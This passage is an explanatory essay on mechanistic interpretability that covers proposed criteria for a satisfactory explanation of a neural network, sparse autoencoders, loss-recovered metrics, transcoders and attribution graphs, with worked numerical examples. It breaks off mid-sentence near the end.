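# What would count as satisfactory mechanistic interpretability, and which uses depend on it

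## Background: what it means to explain a network from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network by the computations inside it. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines it as reverse engineering a network from its learned weights down to algorithms that people can interpret. Most other methods study a network from the outside. A researcher feeds it inputs and records the outputs, or works out which parts of an input most influenced the result. These methods take little effort and apply widely, but they don't show how the network arrived at its answer, and two networks can reach identical answers in quite different ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), gives the example of image models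 that recognised fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model would do well on a test set full of photos of fishermen holding their catch.

### Weights, activations, layers and loss

InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, receives a photograph and returns a label. Researchers did much of the early interpretability work on it. It consists of layers, each containing many small units called neurons. Each neuron produces one number, its activation, which varies with the photograph. To compute it, the neuron multiplies activations from the previous layer by numbers called weights, which stay the same for every photograph. It then adds up the products and changes a negative total to zero.

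*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that a car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the neuron has a weight of 2 on "windows above", a weight of 2 on "wheels below", and a constant of −3. If a photograph shows both, each with an activation of 1, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the neuron is active. If it shows a bicycle, which has wheels but no windows, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, which is set to zero, and the neuron is inactive. So the neuron computes something close to "windows AND wheels".

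Training sets those numbers using the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Each step changes every weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss, and training repeats this many times. The developers design the procedure but don't set the weights by hand, and the resulting weights have no comments or labels.

The same vocabulary applies to language models, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Nearly all language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. Both add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, from which later components take their inputs.

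### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

A network's file contains all its weights, and no description of the network could be more accurate. But without its labels, the toy neuron is just "2, 2, −3", and a reader can't tell that it has anything to do with cars. Olah's 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares this to a line of code such as y = x + 5, which is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. A weight links an earlier activation to a later one, so its meaning depends on what both activations mean.

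It is impractical to explain a network from the outside by tabulating what it does for every possible input. The volume of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a small photograph has thousands. Olah points out that programmers face the same difficulty with any large program and get around it by reading the code, which is finite. Mechanistic interpretability depends on the network's weights being finite too.

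Size is only part of the problem, though. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group working on AI alignment theory, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks trained on algorithmic tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and constants like the −3 above), so even the largest could be printed on a few sheets of paper. ARC's researchers still do not think the field is close to fully understanding these models, in the demanding sense they have in mind. They suspect that models with a few hundred parameters must become easy to understand before anyone fully understands one with billions.

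We can know what task a network performs without knowing how it performs it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the numbers and wrap around at the end, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers made sense of this method only in retrospect.

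### Features, superposition, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own processing, that the network represents internally, such as "wheels below". Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions in a layer's activations. In a layer with two neurons, each photograph corresponds to a point on a plane whose axes are the two neurons' activations. A direction is an arrow on that plane, and the feature is strong when the point lies far along the arrow. A single neuron represents the feature if the arrow runs along an axis; otherwise both neurons represent it together.

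The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Olah is unhappy with defining it as "any function of the input", because an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats would then count as a feature as much as cars do. He also has doubts about the definition "a property that people can name", because networks may use properties for which people have no name. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires that a feature's activation predict the presence of some concept and that the feature have a causal role in how the network expresses that concept. The survey does not require features to be straight directions, because researchers have found representations that fit no single direction well.

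A network uses superposition when it stores more features than it has neurons. InceptionV1 has a car neuron, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature across several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Another of its neurons responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Superposition is possible because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, but it makes the weights much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 connections. It is still uncertain how much superposition explains about large language models. Researchers have found many neurons with several meanings in these models, but Barez and colleagues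 cite work in which such neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons.

The usual tool for pulling overlapping features apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has to reconstruct those activations as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, with only a few of the directions active at a time. In the basic version, training minimises

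‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original set of activations, ĥ the reconstruction, z the list of feature strengths, ‖z‖₁ the sum of their sizes, and λ the price of using more of them. Neither term rewards features that a person can name. That many of them turn out to be nameable is an empirical finding, and nothing in the training guarantees it.

A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together produce a particular behaviour. The window and wheel features, the car neuron and the weights between them form a small circuit. Olah and colleagues examined in more detail the circuit behind InceptionV1's curve detectors, which are neurons that each respond to a curve at a particular angle. Each detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors at similar angles, arranged in the shape of the curve, and negative weights from those at the opposite angle. Someone looking at the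 weights can see how the detection works. Such an account can also be tested and found wrong, because a researcher who has understood the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight.

Ablation means replacing a part's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what depends on it. In the toy example, setting "wheels below" to zero stops the car neuron from firing even when the image shows a car. Researchers need such interventions because correlations inside a network are easy to find and easy to misread. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes the layer just before the one where a vision network first detects dog heads. That earlier layer already has features for snouts, fur and eyes, so a simple classifier trained on its activations will pick out dog heads very accurately. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the layer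 itself contains a dog-head detector.

### The comparison with reverse engineering software

Writers in the field often compare networks to compiled programs, and Olah sets out the comparison term by term. The last column of the table below adds the car example.

| Compiled program | Neural network | Car example |
|---|---|---|
| Program binary | Weights | 2, 2, −3 |
| Processor that runs it | Architecture | The layers, and the rule "add up, then cut off below zero" |
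| Memory | Activations | The values for one photograph |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction | "Wheels below" |

A person who reverse engineers a program starts by gathering information about it. She may run a disassembler, which converts the binary into assembly code, or find old design documents. She uses this information to build a conceptual model of what the program does, perhaps as a flow diagram or her own code. Then she checks the model against the program, and if it explains the program badly, she gathers more information or builds a better model.

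Sharkey and colleagues divide the work on networks in the same way, into decomposition, description and validation. Lee Sharkey, the first author, has also called the first two steps "mathematical description" and "semantic description". A mathematical description breaks the network into unlabelled parts and states how they interact. For example, direction 4,107 in one layer might add twice its value to direction 212 in the next. A semantic description states in words or concepts what the parts do, so that direction 4,107 becomes "wheels" and direction 212 becomes "cars". Validation tests whether those labels predict anything. If direction 4,107 does represent wheels, ablating it should make the network worse at recognising cars and bicycles but have little effect on how it recognises dogs. If the prediction fails, either the labels are wrong or the network needs to be decomposed differently.

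The analogy has its limits. Most programs keep one thing in each place in memory, because that suits both programmers and the hardware, whereas superposition spreads one thing over many places. Another difference matters more for judging the result. Someone reconstructing a compiled program could in principle compare the reconstruction with the original source code, but a trained network never had any, so we can check an explanation only against the network itself.

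### Where the aim came from

Researchers were looking inside neural networks in the 1980s and earlier, according to Barez and colleagues, long before the field had a name. The present programme took shape in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, by Chris Olah and his co-authors at OpenAI. They suggested that single neurons, and even single weights, were worth serious investigation, and made three claims that they labelled speculative: that features are the fundamental units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits which people can study and understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their evidence came from vision models, and they admitted that it was anecdotal for the third claim. Others later applied the approach to language models, where superposition has made the larger structures much harder to find.

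*Zoom In* also contained the idea behind the field's larger ambition. It is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network's behaviour, but claims about how a small enough circuit behaves are questions of mathematical reasoning. If researchers could, with enough effort, break claims about the network down into claims about circuits, circuits might serve as what Olah and colleagues called "a kind of epistemic foundation for interpretability".

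In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah described what researchers might build on an understanding of circuits. He expected much of the exciting work to happen at a higher level, for instance on families of features that differ only in an angle or a language. Researchers could return to circuits when a claim needed checking, much as mathematicians can return to axioms and programmers to assembly instructions. He ultimately wanted to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers the worst case, including inputs unlike any that anyone has tried, whereas ordinary testing measures average performance over some range of inputs. Olah suggested that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate, and so a way to account for everything the model can do. He called this idea vague and highly speculative, and thought there was a significant chance it would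 not work.

How complete an explanation needs to be depends on its use. Olah and colleagues had seven lines of evidence for their account of the curve detectors, including a version of the circuit with every weight set by hand, which behaved much like the original. They still could not rule out that some other, rare stimulus also activates these neurons, and they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. These gaps hardly matter for most purposes, but a claim about what a network will never do could be wrong because of the rare stimulus or the small weights.

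Researchers differ on how much an explanation has to cover. Bereska and Gavves, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), describe the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. For Sharkey and colleagues, a person understands a network if knowing its mechanisms lets her predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. Barez and colleagues write that explanations are often incomplete in practice. An analysis may find one path by which a model retrieves a fact about Paris and leave open whether there are others. Some researchers want the full causal account even if it takes a lot of resources, while others accept a partial one if it lets them monitor or steer a model. An explanation that described every weight separately would be longer than the network and no easier to understand,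 so any usable explanation leaves something out. How much can it leave out, and for which purposes?

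## The proposed criterion: an accurate and short description of the whole network

In April 2024 Lee Sharkey proposed that mechanistic interpretability would be satisfactory once researchers could automate the deep description of decompiled networks. He thought most of the steps were achievable fairly soon, but only by a whole community of researchers.

A decompiled network behaves approximately like the original, but it computes with separate features instead of neurons that each mix several features. A deep description of a feature covers what activates it, what it causes and how it relates to features already described. "Responds to curves at this angle" is a shallow description of a curve detector. A deeper one adds that curves at the opposite angle suppress it and names the shapes it helps later layers detect.

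The work has to be automatic because there is too much to describe by hand. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on a single layer of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A person who spent one minute on each feature, working without a break, would need about thirty years.

Sharkey wanted to describe the whole network first and then draw hypotheses from that description. Much research on circuits instead begins with a task that a researcher has picked. He distrusted that approach because he doubted that a network divides its work into the same tasks as people do, or that attention heads are its natural parts.

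### Accuracy and length

Sharkey judges a method by four quantities, which are accuracy and length for each of the two kinds of description.

| | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical description | How closely the parts together reproduce the network's behaviour | How many parts there are |
| Semantic description | How well the account in words predicts what the network does | How many words or concepts it needs |

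More accurate descriptions of a network tend to be longer, and the full list of weights is the extreme case. The toy car neuron from the background had weights of 2 and 2 and a constant of −3. The description "windows and wheels" is short, and it is correct when each feature is clearly present or absent. But if a blurred photograph gives both features an activation of 0.7, the total is 1.4 + 1.4 − 3 = −0.2, so the neuron stays inactive even though the car has both. "Windows and wheels, with strengths that add up to more than 1.5" is also correct for the blurred photograph, but it is longer. A real neuron can have thousands of incoming weights, and every correction of this kind lengthens the description.

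For Sharkey, progress means finding parts that allow a more accurate description of the same length, or an equally accurate one that is shorter. He used the four quantities to explain why earlier choices had disappointed. Attribution maps, which highlight the pieces of an input that most influenced an output, often gave misleading accounts, so they failed on semantic accuracy. Descriptions in terms of neurons were too long, because there are many neurons and, due to superposition, a description has to list several unrelated meanings for each.

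Singular value decomposition (SVD) replaces the neurons with perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variation in the activations each one explains. A researcher can drop the directions that explain the least, which arguably shortens the mathematical description. But a layer of 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 perpendicular directions. If the layer stores 5,000 features, the directions have to mix them, and the semantic description is still too long.

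Polytopes have a different defect, which is that their mathematical description is far too long. In a network of neurons that cut off at zero, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. Inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off form a region called a polytope, and within that region the network is exactly a linear function of its input. But ten neurons allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and a hundred allow up to about 10³⁰. Sharkey still considered polytopes in some sense more accurate than directions.

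In 2024 Sharkey favoured sparse autoencoders because their training objective already contains two of the four quantities. The reconstruction term rewards mathematical accuracy, and the sparsity term rewards using few features on each input. He admitted that he expected short semantic descriptions as well only because the method seemed to work and because he vaguely assumed that the data consist of sparse features.

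### Loss recovered, and how it flatters

An autoencoder can reproduce most of an activation and still lose a small component that later layers depend on. So researchers usually run the language model with the reconstruction in place of the original activations and measure how much its predictions suffer. They report the result as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original)

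L_original is the loss of the untouched model, L_reconstructed is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_ablated is the loss after setting the same activations to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that a dictionary that always outputs zero scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) uses the same formula and treats the score as a measure of faithfulness.

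Suppose the original loss is 3.00, ablation raises it to 8.00, and the reconstruction gives 3.30. Then

(8.00 − 3.30) / (8.00 − 3.00) = 4.70 / 5.00 = 94%

That may be further from complete than it sounds, because the gap between 3.00 and 8.00 can include very elementary knowledge that much smaller models also have, such as which words are common and how sentences fit together.

The score also depends on the choice of ablation. If a researcher replaced the activations with their average instead of zero, and the loss rose only to 5.00, the same reconstruction would score (5.00 − 3.30) / (5.00 − 3.00) = 85%. The model's loss with the reconstruction in place would still be 3.30.

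Training compute gives a better sense of scale. A language model's loss falls slowly as its developers spend more compute on training, and in 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated that it falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05. In the example, the reconstruction raised the loss by a factor of 3.30 / 3.00 = 1.10. The equivalent share of compute is therefore

1.10^(−1/0.05) = 1.10^(−20) ≈ 0.15

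With the reconstruction in place, the model predicts text about as well as one trained with 15% of the compute. The figure is rough, since the exponent is an early estimate and the formula ignores the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Still, it shows how quickly the compute equivalent drops while loss recovered stays high:

| Loss with reconstruction | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of training compute |
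|---|---|---|
| 3.04 | 99.2% | 77% |
| 3.10 | 98% | 52% |
| 3.30 | 94% | 15% |
| 3.50 | 90% | 5% |

In practice, too, a dictionary can score well and still make the model much worse. The 16-million-feature dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scores 98.2% on loss recovered, but with it in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. They explain that the metric's baseline, zeroing the residual stream, does so much damage that even a very poor account of the model's behaviour can score well. The dictionary also replaced the activations at only one layer, whereas a fully decompiled network would have to replace them at every layer.

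A higher score does not guarantee better features either. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes a good balance of sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient, because small improvements in that balance do not reliably improve results on the tasks people want the features for.

### How much compute should an explanation keep?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, responded to Sharkey's proposal by betting that mild changes to sparse autoencoders would not let researchers write short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75% of the training compute of a model's components.

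Greenblatt's test covers the semantic description as well as the mathematical one. Reconstructing activations isn't enough, because a dictionary can do that without anyone knowing what its features mean. The model has to keep its performance when it runs on what the explanation predicts. With the exponent used above, a standard of 75% of the compute allows the loss to rise only from 3.00 to about 3.04, which means 99.1% of the loss is recovered. Greenblatt suggested starting with a tiny part of a realistic language model and allowing a huge amount of labour, to find out whether anyone can meet the standard. He gave full success about a 5% chance before AI massively speeds up the research.

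The reasoning goes back to a December 2023 debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), in which the participants disagreed about how much of a model's performance an explanation has to account for. The sceptics pointed out that GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, already closes most of the performance gap between an ablated model and GPT-4. An explanation that recovered 90% of GPT-4's performance on this measure might therefore describe only abilities that GPT-2 small also has, and leave out whatever makes GPT-4 capable or dangerous. The sceptics estimated that recovering anything less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, though they said this figure needed checking.

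The other side replied that much of GPT-4's advantage may come from a few crucial places where it is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from being one per cent better at everything. An explanation could cover those places without reaching 99% overall. Some of the lost performance may also come from the test itself, because substituted activations can put later layers in states that never occurred in training. Both sides liked the idea of taking tasks that only a large model can do, such as hard multiple-choice questions, and looking for a small circuit that preserves 80% of the large model's advantage over a small model. The sceptics expected the attempt to fail, and added that finding such a circuit would not amount to explaining it.

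The most thorough account of a single component in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* is of an attention head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat certain earlier words. When researchers restricted the head to roughly that behaviour, it kept 77% of its effect on the loss over ordinary text. When they restricted it to a more specific version of the account, it kept 30 to 40%, which the sceptics would not call a complete explanation.

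Results like this come from parts that researchers chose because they looked promising. A stricter version of the compute standard requires success on nearly any part picked at random. The explanation should capture 90% of what training put into the part, and the 10% it misses should be no more important than the rest. By one estimate, even the work on curve detectors explained about half of the loss, and probably well under 10% of what training had put into the detectors.

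### A manual as large as the model

Greenblatt also objected that there are good reasons to think a full explanation couldn't be much smaller than the network. A 10-terabyte model might need a manual of about the same size, equivalent to ten million books as long as *Moby-Dick*. An author could use human concepts such as "wheels" without defining them, which might shorten the manual a hundredfold, but it would still fill 100,000 books.

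The description might have to be that long partly because much of what a network learns may not follow from general rules. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that models need much of their complexity to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. An account that fails to anticipate these cases is much less useful for safety, because risks often arise there. The article quotes Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who warns that people looking for explanations search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions. Sharkey's criterion requires a description that is both accurate and short, but one that includes the rare cases may be too long for anyone to read.

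Sharkey's first answer was that AIs could do most of the work. Greenblatt thought this plausible, and probably necessary for any attempt to explain a network from the bottom up. But he wanted people to acknowledge that a "short" or "sparse" description could still be enormous in absolute terms. If only AIs read the description, how well people understand the network depends on how well they can check those AIs.

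Greenblatt suggested that the structure could be stored implicitly, with each part of the description written only when someone asks for it. An auditor who wanted to know why a model refused a request would get descriptions of the features involved in the refusal, while millions of others would stay undescribed. This works well for questions about particular events, but showing that no feature in the model does a certain thing would, in effect, require describing them all. Sharkey likewise expected the share of the network that needs explaining to vary enormously with the use.

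Sharkey also argued that the manual should be compared with the network and its data together, which are far larger than the network alone. Because of superposition, a network can perform different computations on different inputs, depending on which features are present, so he thought people need to describe both to understand it. One commenter objected that a training set has only about twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) for each weight. Sharkey answered that the sizes multiply, because every piece of data interacts with the weights. A network with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens of data would produce a record of up to 2 × 10¹⁹ interactions, so a manual larger than the network could still be a very short description of that record.

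A description of the whole network can be short if many inputs use the same circuits. If a new input combines familiar circuits in an unfamiliar way, its description only has to list those circuits. If every input needed its own new feature, the description of the network would grow as fast as the dataset.

Length may also be the wrong concern at this stage. One critic wanted a basic understanding of combustion engines first, not a description of every plate and cable in a Toyota Corolla. An explanation of combustion engines omits nearly all of the car, but it would be more useful than the complete blueprint to someone who has never seen an engine, though it wouldn't help much in finding a faulty cable.

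### Erik Jenner's doubts about "parts" and "length"

Erik Jenner, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether sparse autoencoders shorten the description at all. They make fewer features active on each input, but they have more features in total and a higher loss. Sharkey agreed that, as a description of the network alone, an autoencoder is longer than the plain list of neurons. The claim that autoencoders give a shorter description therefore depends on describing the network and its data together. Researchers would list which parts are active on each input and then compress the list. Jenner thought this argument depended mostly on what "parts", "active" and "compress" mean, and that even their intuitive meaning was unclear.

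His example was a dictionary with so many features that only one is active at a time. This makes the description of each input as short as possible but useless. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures have the same problem, since an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no structure.

Jenner tried three ways of defining length:

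- Any computer program that approximately reproduces what the network does on the data could count as a description. The shortest such program probably looks nothing like a neural network, and there is little reason to think that autoencoders come close to it.
- A description could be a fixed graph of linear operations, with its parameters as its length. But it is then unclear in what sense an autoencoder describes the data.
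- A description could be a circuit of arithmetic operations, with its connections as its length. Jenner thought this the best of the three, but he saw no clear reason why an autoencoder would beat even the original network.

Jenner also said that anyone willing to accept a large rise in loss could shorten the description by training a smaller network. Sharkey replied that a smaller network with the same performance would do more of its computation in superposition, so the account of what it does with the data would hardly change. But Jenner was talking about a network that performs worse.

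Sharkey would have liked a more formal definition too, but said he was not well placed to provide one. Without it, two teams could assign different lengths to the same explanation and have no way to settle which was right. Other researchers have proposed rival measures, such as the length of a proof about the network or the amount of surprise an account leaves unexplained.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

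Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, begin with what an explanation is. They agree that good explanations compress, but shortness isn't enough. A zip file is smaller than the original file and generally no easier to understand. They define a mechanistic explanation by four properties:

- It is model-level, which means that it explains the neural network itself. The prompts, search tools and other software around the network belong to a larger system.
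- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the network. A convenient fiction might help someone predict the network but would not qualify.
- It is causal-mechanistic, which means that it follows the process step by step from cause to effect without gaps. A correlation between a feature and an output is too little.
- It is falsifiable, which means that some test could show it to be wrong.

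They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match as well. At each layer i, the values sᵢ that follow from the explanation should be close to the network's activations xᵢ, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, the small transformer that learned clock arithmetic can be described as adding the numbers and wrapping around, or in terms of waves. Both accounts predict its answers, so a test that compared only final outputs would rate them equally, but only the wave account matches the intermediate steps.

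Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't think one explanation can be best for everybody. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. Researchers also make assumptions when they choose their tools. Those who train a sparse autoencoder, for example, assume that features are sparse and correspond to linear directions.

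The definition would be of little use if no understandable explanation existed. A network may use concepts that people don't have, though people could learn some of them with good explanations and enough effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if the network's computation depends on it and nobody could ever translate it into human terms. If a decompiled network were full of alien concepts, its semantic description would be impossible to write, even if its features were perfectly separated.

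Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that this won't happen the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence within a certain class, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. They offer no argument that either form is true, and they leave it to others to define the class. But they argue that the field depends on at least the weak form, and that convincing evidence against it should make researchers consider working on something else.

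### Compositional interpretability

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, 2026) is a more mathematical attempt that turns the choice between explanations into an optimisation problem. It separates a network's wiring diagram from the functions that the boxes in the diagram compute. An interpretation can label a box by its place in the diagram or by what it computes, and the two labels must agree. If a box is labelled "wheels" because of its place in the diagram but responds to dog fur, the interpretation is invalid.

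Many interpretations can pass that check, so Gauderis and colleagues need a way to rank them. They use minimum description length, a principle from statistics. For a network N and an explanation E, in simplified notation,

L(N) = L(E) + L(N | E)

L(E), the explanation's complexity, is its length in bits. L(N | E) is the number of extra bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the network, so a low value means high faithfulness.

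Statisticians normally minimise the sum of the two terms, because their data contain noise that no model should reproduce. Researchers know a network's weights exactly, so Gauderis and colleagues keep the terms apart. The user sets a threshold for faithfulness, and the best explanation is the least complex one that meets it. Each part f has to satisfy

d(f, f̂) ≤ ε

where f̂ is the function that a reader could rebuild from the explanation of that part, d measures how far it is from the real one, and ε is the tolerance.

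"A mathematical function" is a true description of the car neuron, but nobody could rebuild the neuron from it. A reader given "windows and wheels" might build a function that outputs 1 when both features are above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If every feature in the photographs is either 0 or 1, this function matches the neuron exactly. On the blurred photograph, where both features are 0.7, it outputs 1 and the neuron outputs 0. Whether the description passes therefore depends on which photographs the user includes when measuring d, so a user who cares about rare inputs has to include them.

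The complexity of an explanation depends on who reads it, which makes it hard to measure directly. Gauderis and colleagues prove an upper bound:

L(E) ≤ L_rep + L_int

L_rep is the length of the description of the wiring and the function of each part. L_int is the length of the description that relates those functions to human concepts. They roughly correspond to Sharkey's mathematical and semantic lengths.

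Breaking a network into simpler parts lowers this bound only if it reduces L_rep by more than it increases L_int. Suppose that splitting one complicated part into five simple ones shortens the mathematical description by 1,000 bits. The total falls by 700 bits if relating the five parts to human concepts takes 300 more bits than before, but it rises by 500 if the parts are so unfamiliar that this takes 1,500 more.

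This partly answers Jenner. A part is a box in the diagram, and every box and connection adds to the description's length, so a dictionary with a separate feature for every input would be very long even if few features were active at once. But the number of bits also depends on the code used to write the parts down. Simpler mathematics is guaranteed to lower the total only if the code already gives shorter lengths to the networks that people find easier to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues state this condition explicitly and suggest favouring properties such as sparsity. Researchers would have to test on people whether such a code matches what people find easy to interpret.

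The framework is theoretical. To automate the search for better parts, researchers would need measures of faithfulness and complexity that a computer can evaluate efficiently. Gauderis and colleagues leave those measures to future research, along with describing the parts and validating the descriptions.

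## Decompiling a network into separate parts

Gauderis and colleagues state what would make one set of parts better than another, but they leave open how to find a good set. Sharkey's 2024 proposal included a procedure for finding one, which starts from a trained network and a large sample of text and should end with a decompiled network. Later work has kept some of the steps and replaced others.

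### Sharkey's procedure

The first step is to train a sparse autoencoder at every layer. A researcher can then list which features are active at each layer for any input. The list doesn't show how the features in one layer produce those in the next, because the original network still performs that computation.

The second step connects the features of adjacent layers. For each pair, the researcher trains a transcoder, which is like an autoencoder except that it has to output something other than its input. Here it predicts the features of the second layer from those of the first. In the car example, it would predict the strength of "car" from the strengths of "windows above" and "wheels below".

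The simplest transcoder is a table of weights, one for each pair of features. But it can only add up contributions, so it can't make the car feature active only when windows and wheels are both present. Sharkey therefore leaned towards transcoders with sparse units of their own. One unit might respond to windows and wheels together and pass its activation on to the car feature.

The last step is to chain the transcoders together. The first dictionary converts text into features, each transcoder passes features to the next layer, and the chain predicts the next token from the final features, without using the original neurons. A researcher could then find out how strongly one feature influences another by reading the weights between them, instead of running a separate experiment for each pair.

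Sharkey guessed, with wide uncertainty, that a community of researchers could do this in about a year and a half, or by late 2025.

### Where error enters

Every autoencoder reproduces its layer imperfectly. Some of the error comes from the training objective itself. The basic objective charges a price λ for the strength of each active feature, so the autoencoder reports features as weaker than they are. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with strength 1, and λ is 0.2. The autoencoder chooses the strength z that minimises

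(1 − z)² + 0.2z

and the minimum is at z = 0.9. Sharkey and a collaborator tried to correct this undershooting and had what he called modest success.

An autoencoder can also learn features that later layers don't use, because those features still help it reconstruct the activations. Sharkey and other collaborators changed the objective so that the reconstruction also had to preserve what happened in later layers. Fewer features could then explain the same amount of the network's performance.

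Small errors add up when every layer runs on the output of the one before. Suppose replacing any one layer leaves the network's answer unchanged on 96% of inputs, and the layers fail independently. Replacing 17 layers then leaves the answer unchanged on 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 50% of inputs.

Attention is a separate difficulty because each attention head determines which earlier positions in the text it takes information from. In 2024, researchers could train autoencoders on the heads' outputs but had no satisfactory way to break down how the heads select positions. Several heads may also share one computation, so that no single head has an interpretable role. Sharkey thought nobody could fully decompile a network without solving these problems.

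Finally, a feature can persist through many layers. Once a network has recognised the word "Copenhagen", the information stays in the residual stream, and later layers may strengthen it. Separate dictionaries for each layer list the same feature repeatedly, which makes the description longer without adding anything.

### Replacing the MLPs

In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders more directly, training one to stand in for the MLP itself. Tracing how one autoencoder feature affects another through an MLP is very hard, because a feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own cut-off. The transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, using many more units than the MLP has but activating few at a time. A researcher can then follow one feature's influence on another without going through the original neurons.

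Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to features that span layers. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ aℓ

where a₁ is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and D₁→ℓ contains the weights with which those features write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the reconstruction error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. "Copenhagen" can now be one feature that writes to many layers.

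A team at Anthropic trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model the company released in October 2024. The largest transcoder had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
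| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

With its MLPs replaced, the 18-layer model predicted the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text because they only tested tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a decompiled network that gives a different answer on half of them is a poor substitute for the original. The decompilation is also only partial, because it kept the original's attention layers.

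### The graph for one prompt

For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues didn't use the bare replacement to explain individual answers. They built a corrected version for each prompt and drew an attribution graph from it, which shows how features contributed to the output. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, including the attention patterns (how much each position reads from each earlier one).
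2. Run the transcoder on those activations to find the active features.
3. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. Hold the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale activations, at their recorded values.
4. Calculate how much each feature, token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output. A contribution is the source's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the target.
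5. Remove whatever has little influence on the output.

Suppose the target is a feature that makes the model output "Austin". If we use invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 2, a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5, and an error term contributes 0.5, for a total of 4. The graph attributes 3.5 of that total to features that people can examine and leaves the other 0.5 unexplained.

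The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model because the error terms supply whatever the features miss, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. The share of influence that passes through features and tokens instead of error terms is better evidence. For one example prompt, features and tokens accounted for 80% of the input to the important nodes. A stricter score, which counts only complete paths from the prompt to the output, was 61%. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 78% and 37%.

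Step 5 involves the trade-off between accuracy and length that Sharkey described. For a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, the stronger the pruning, the less the graph explains:

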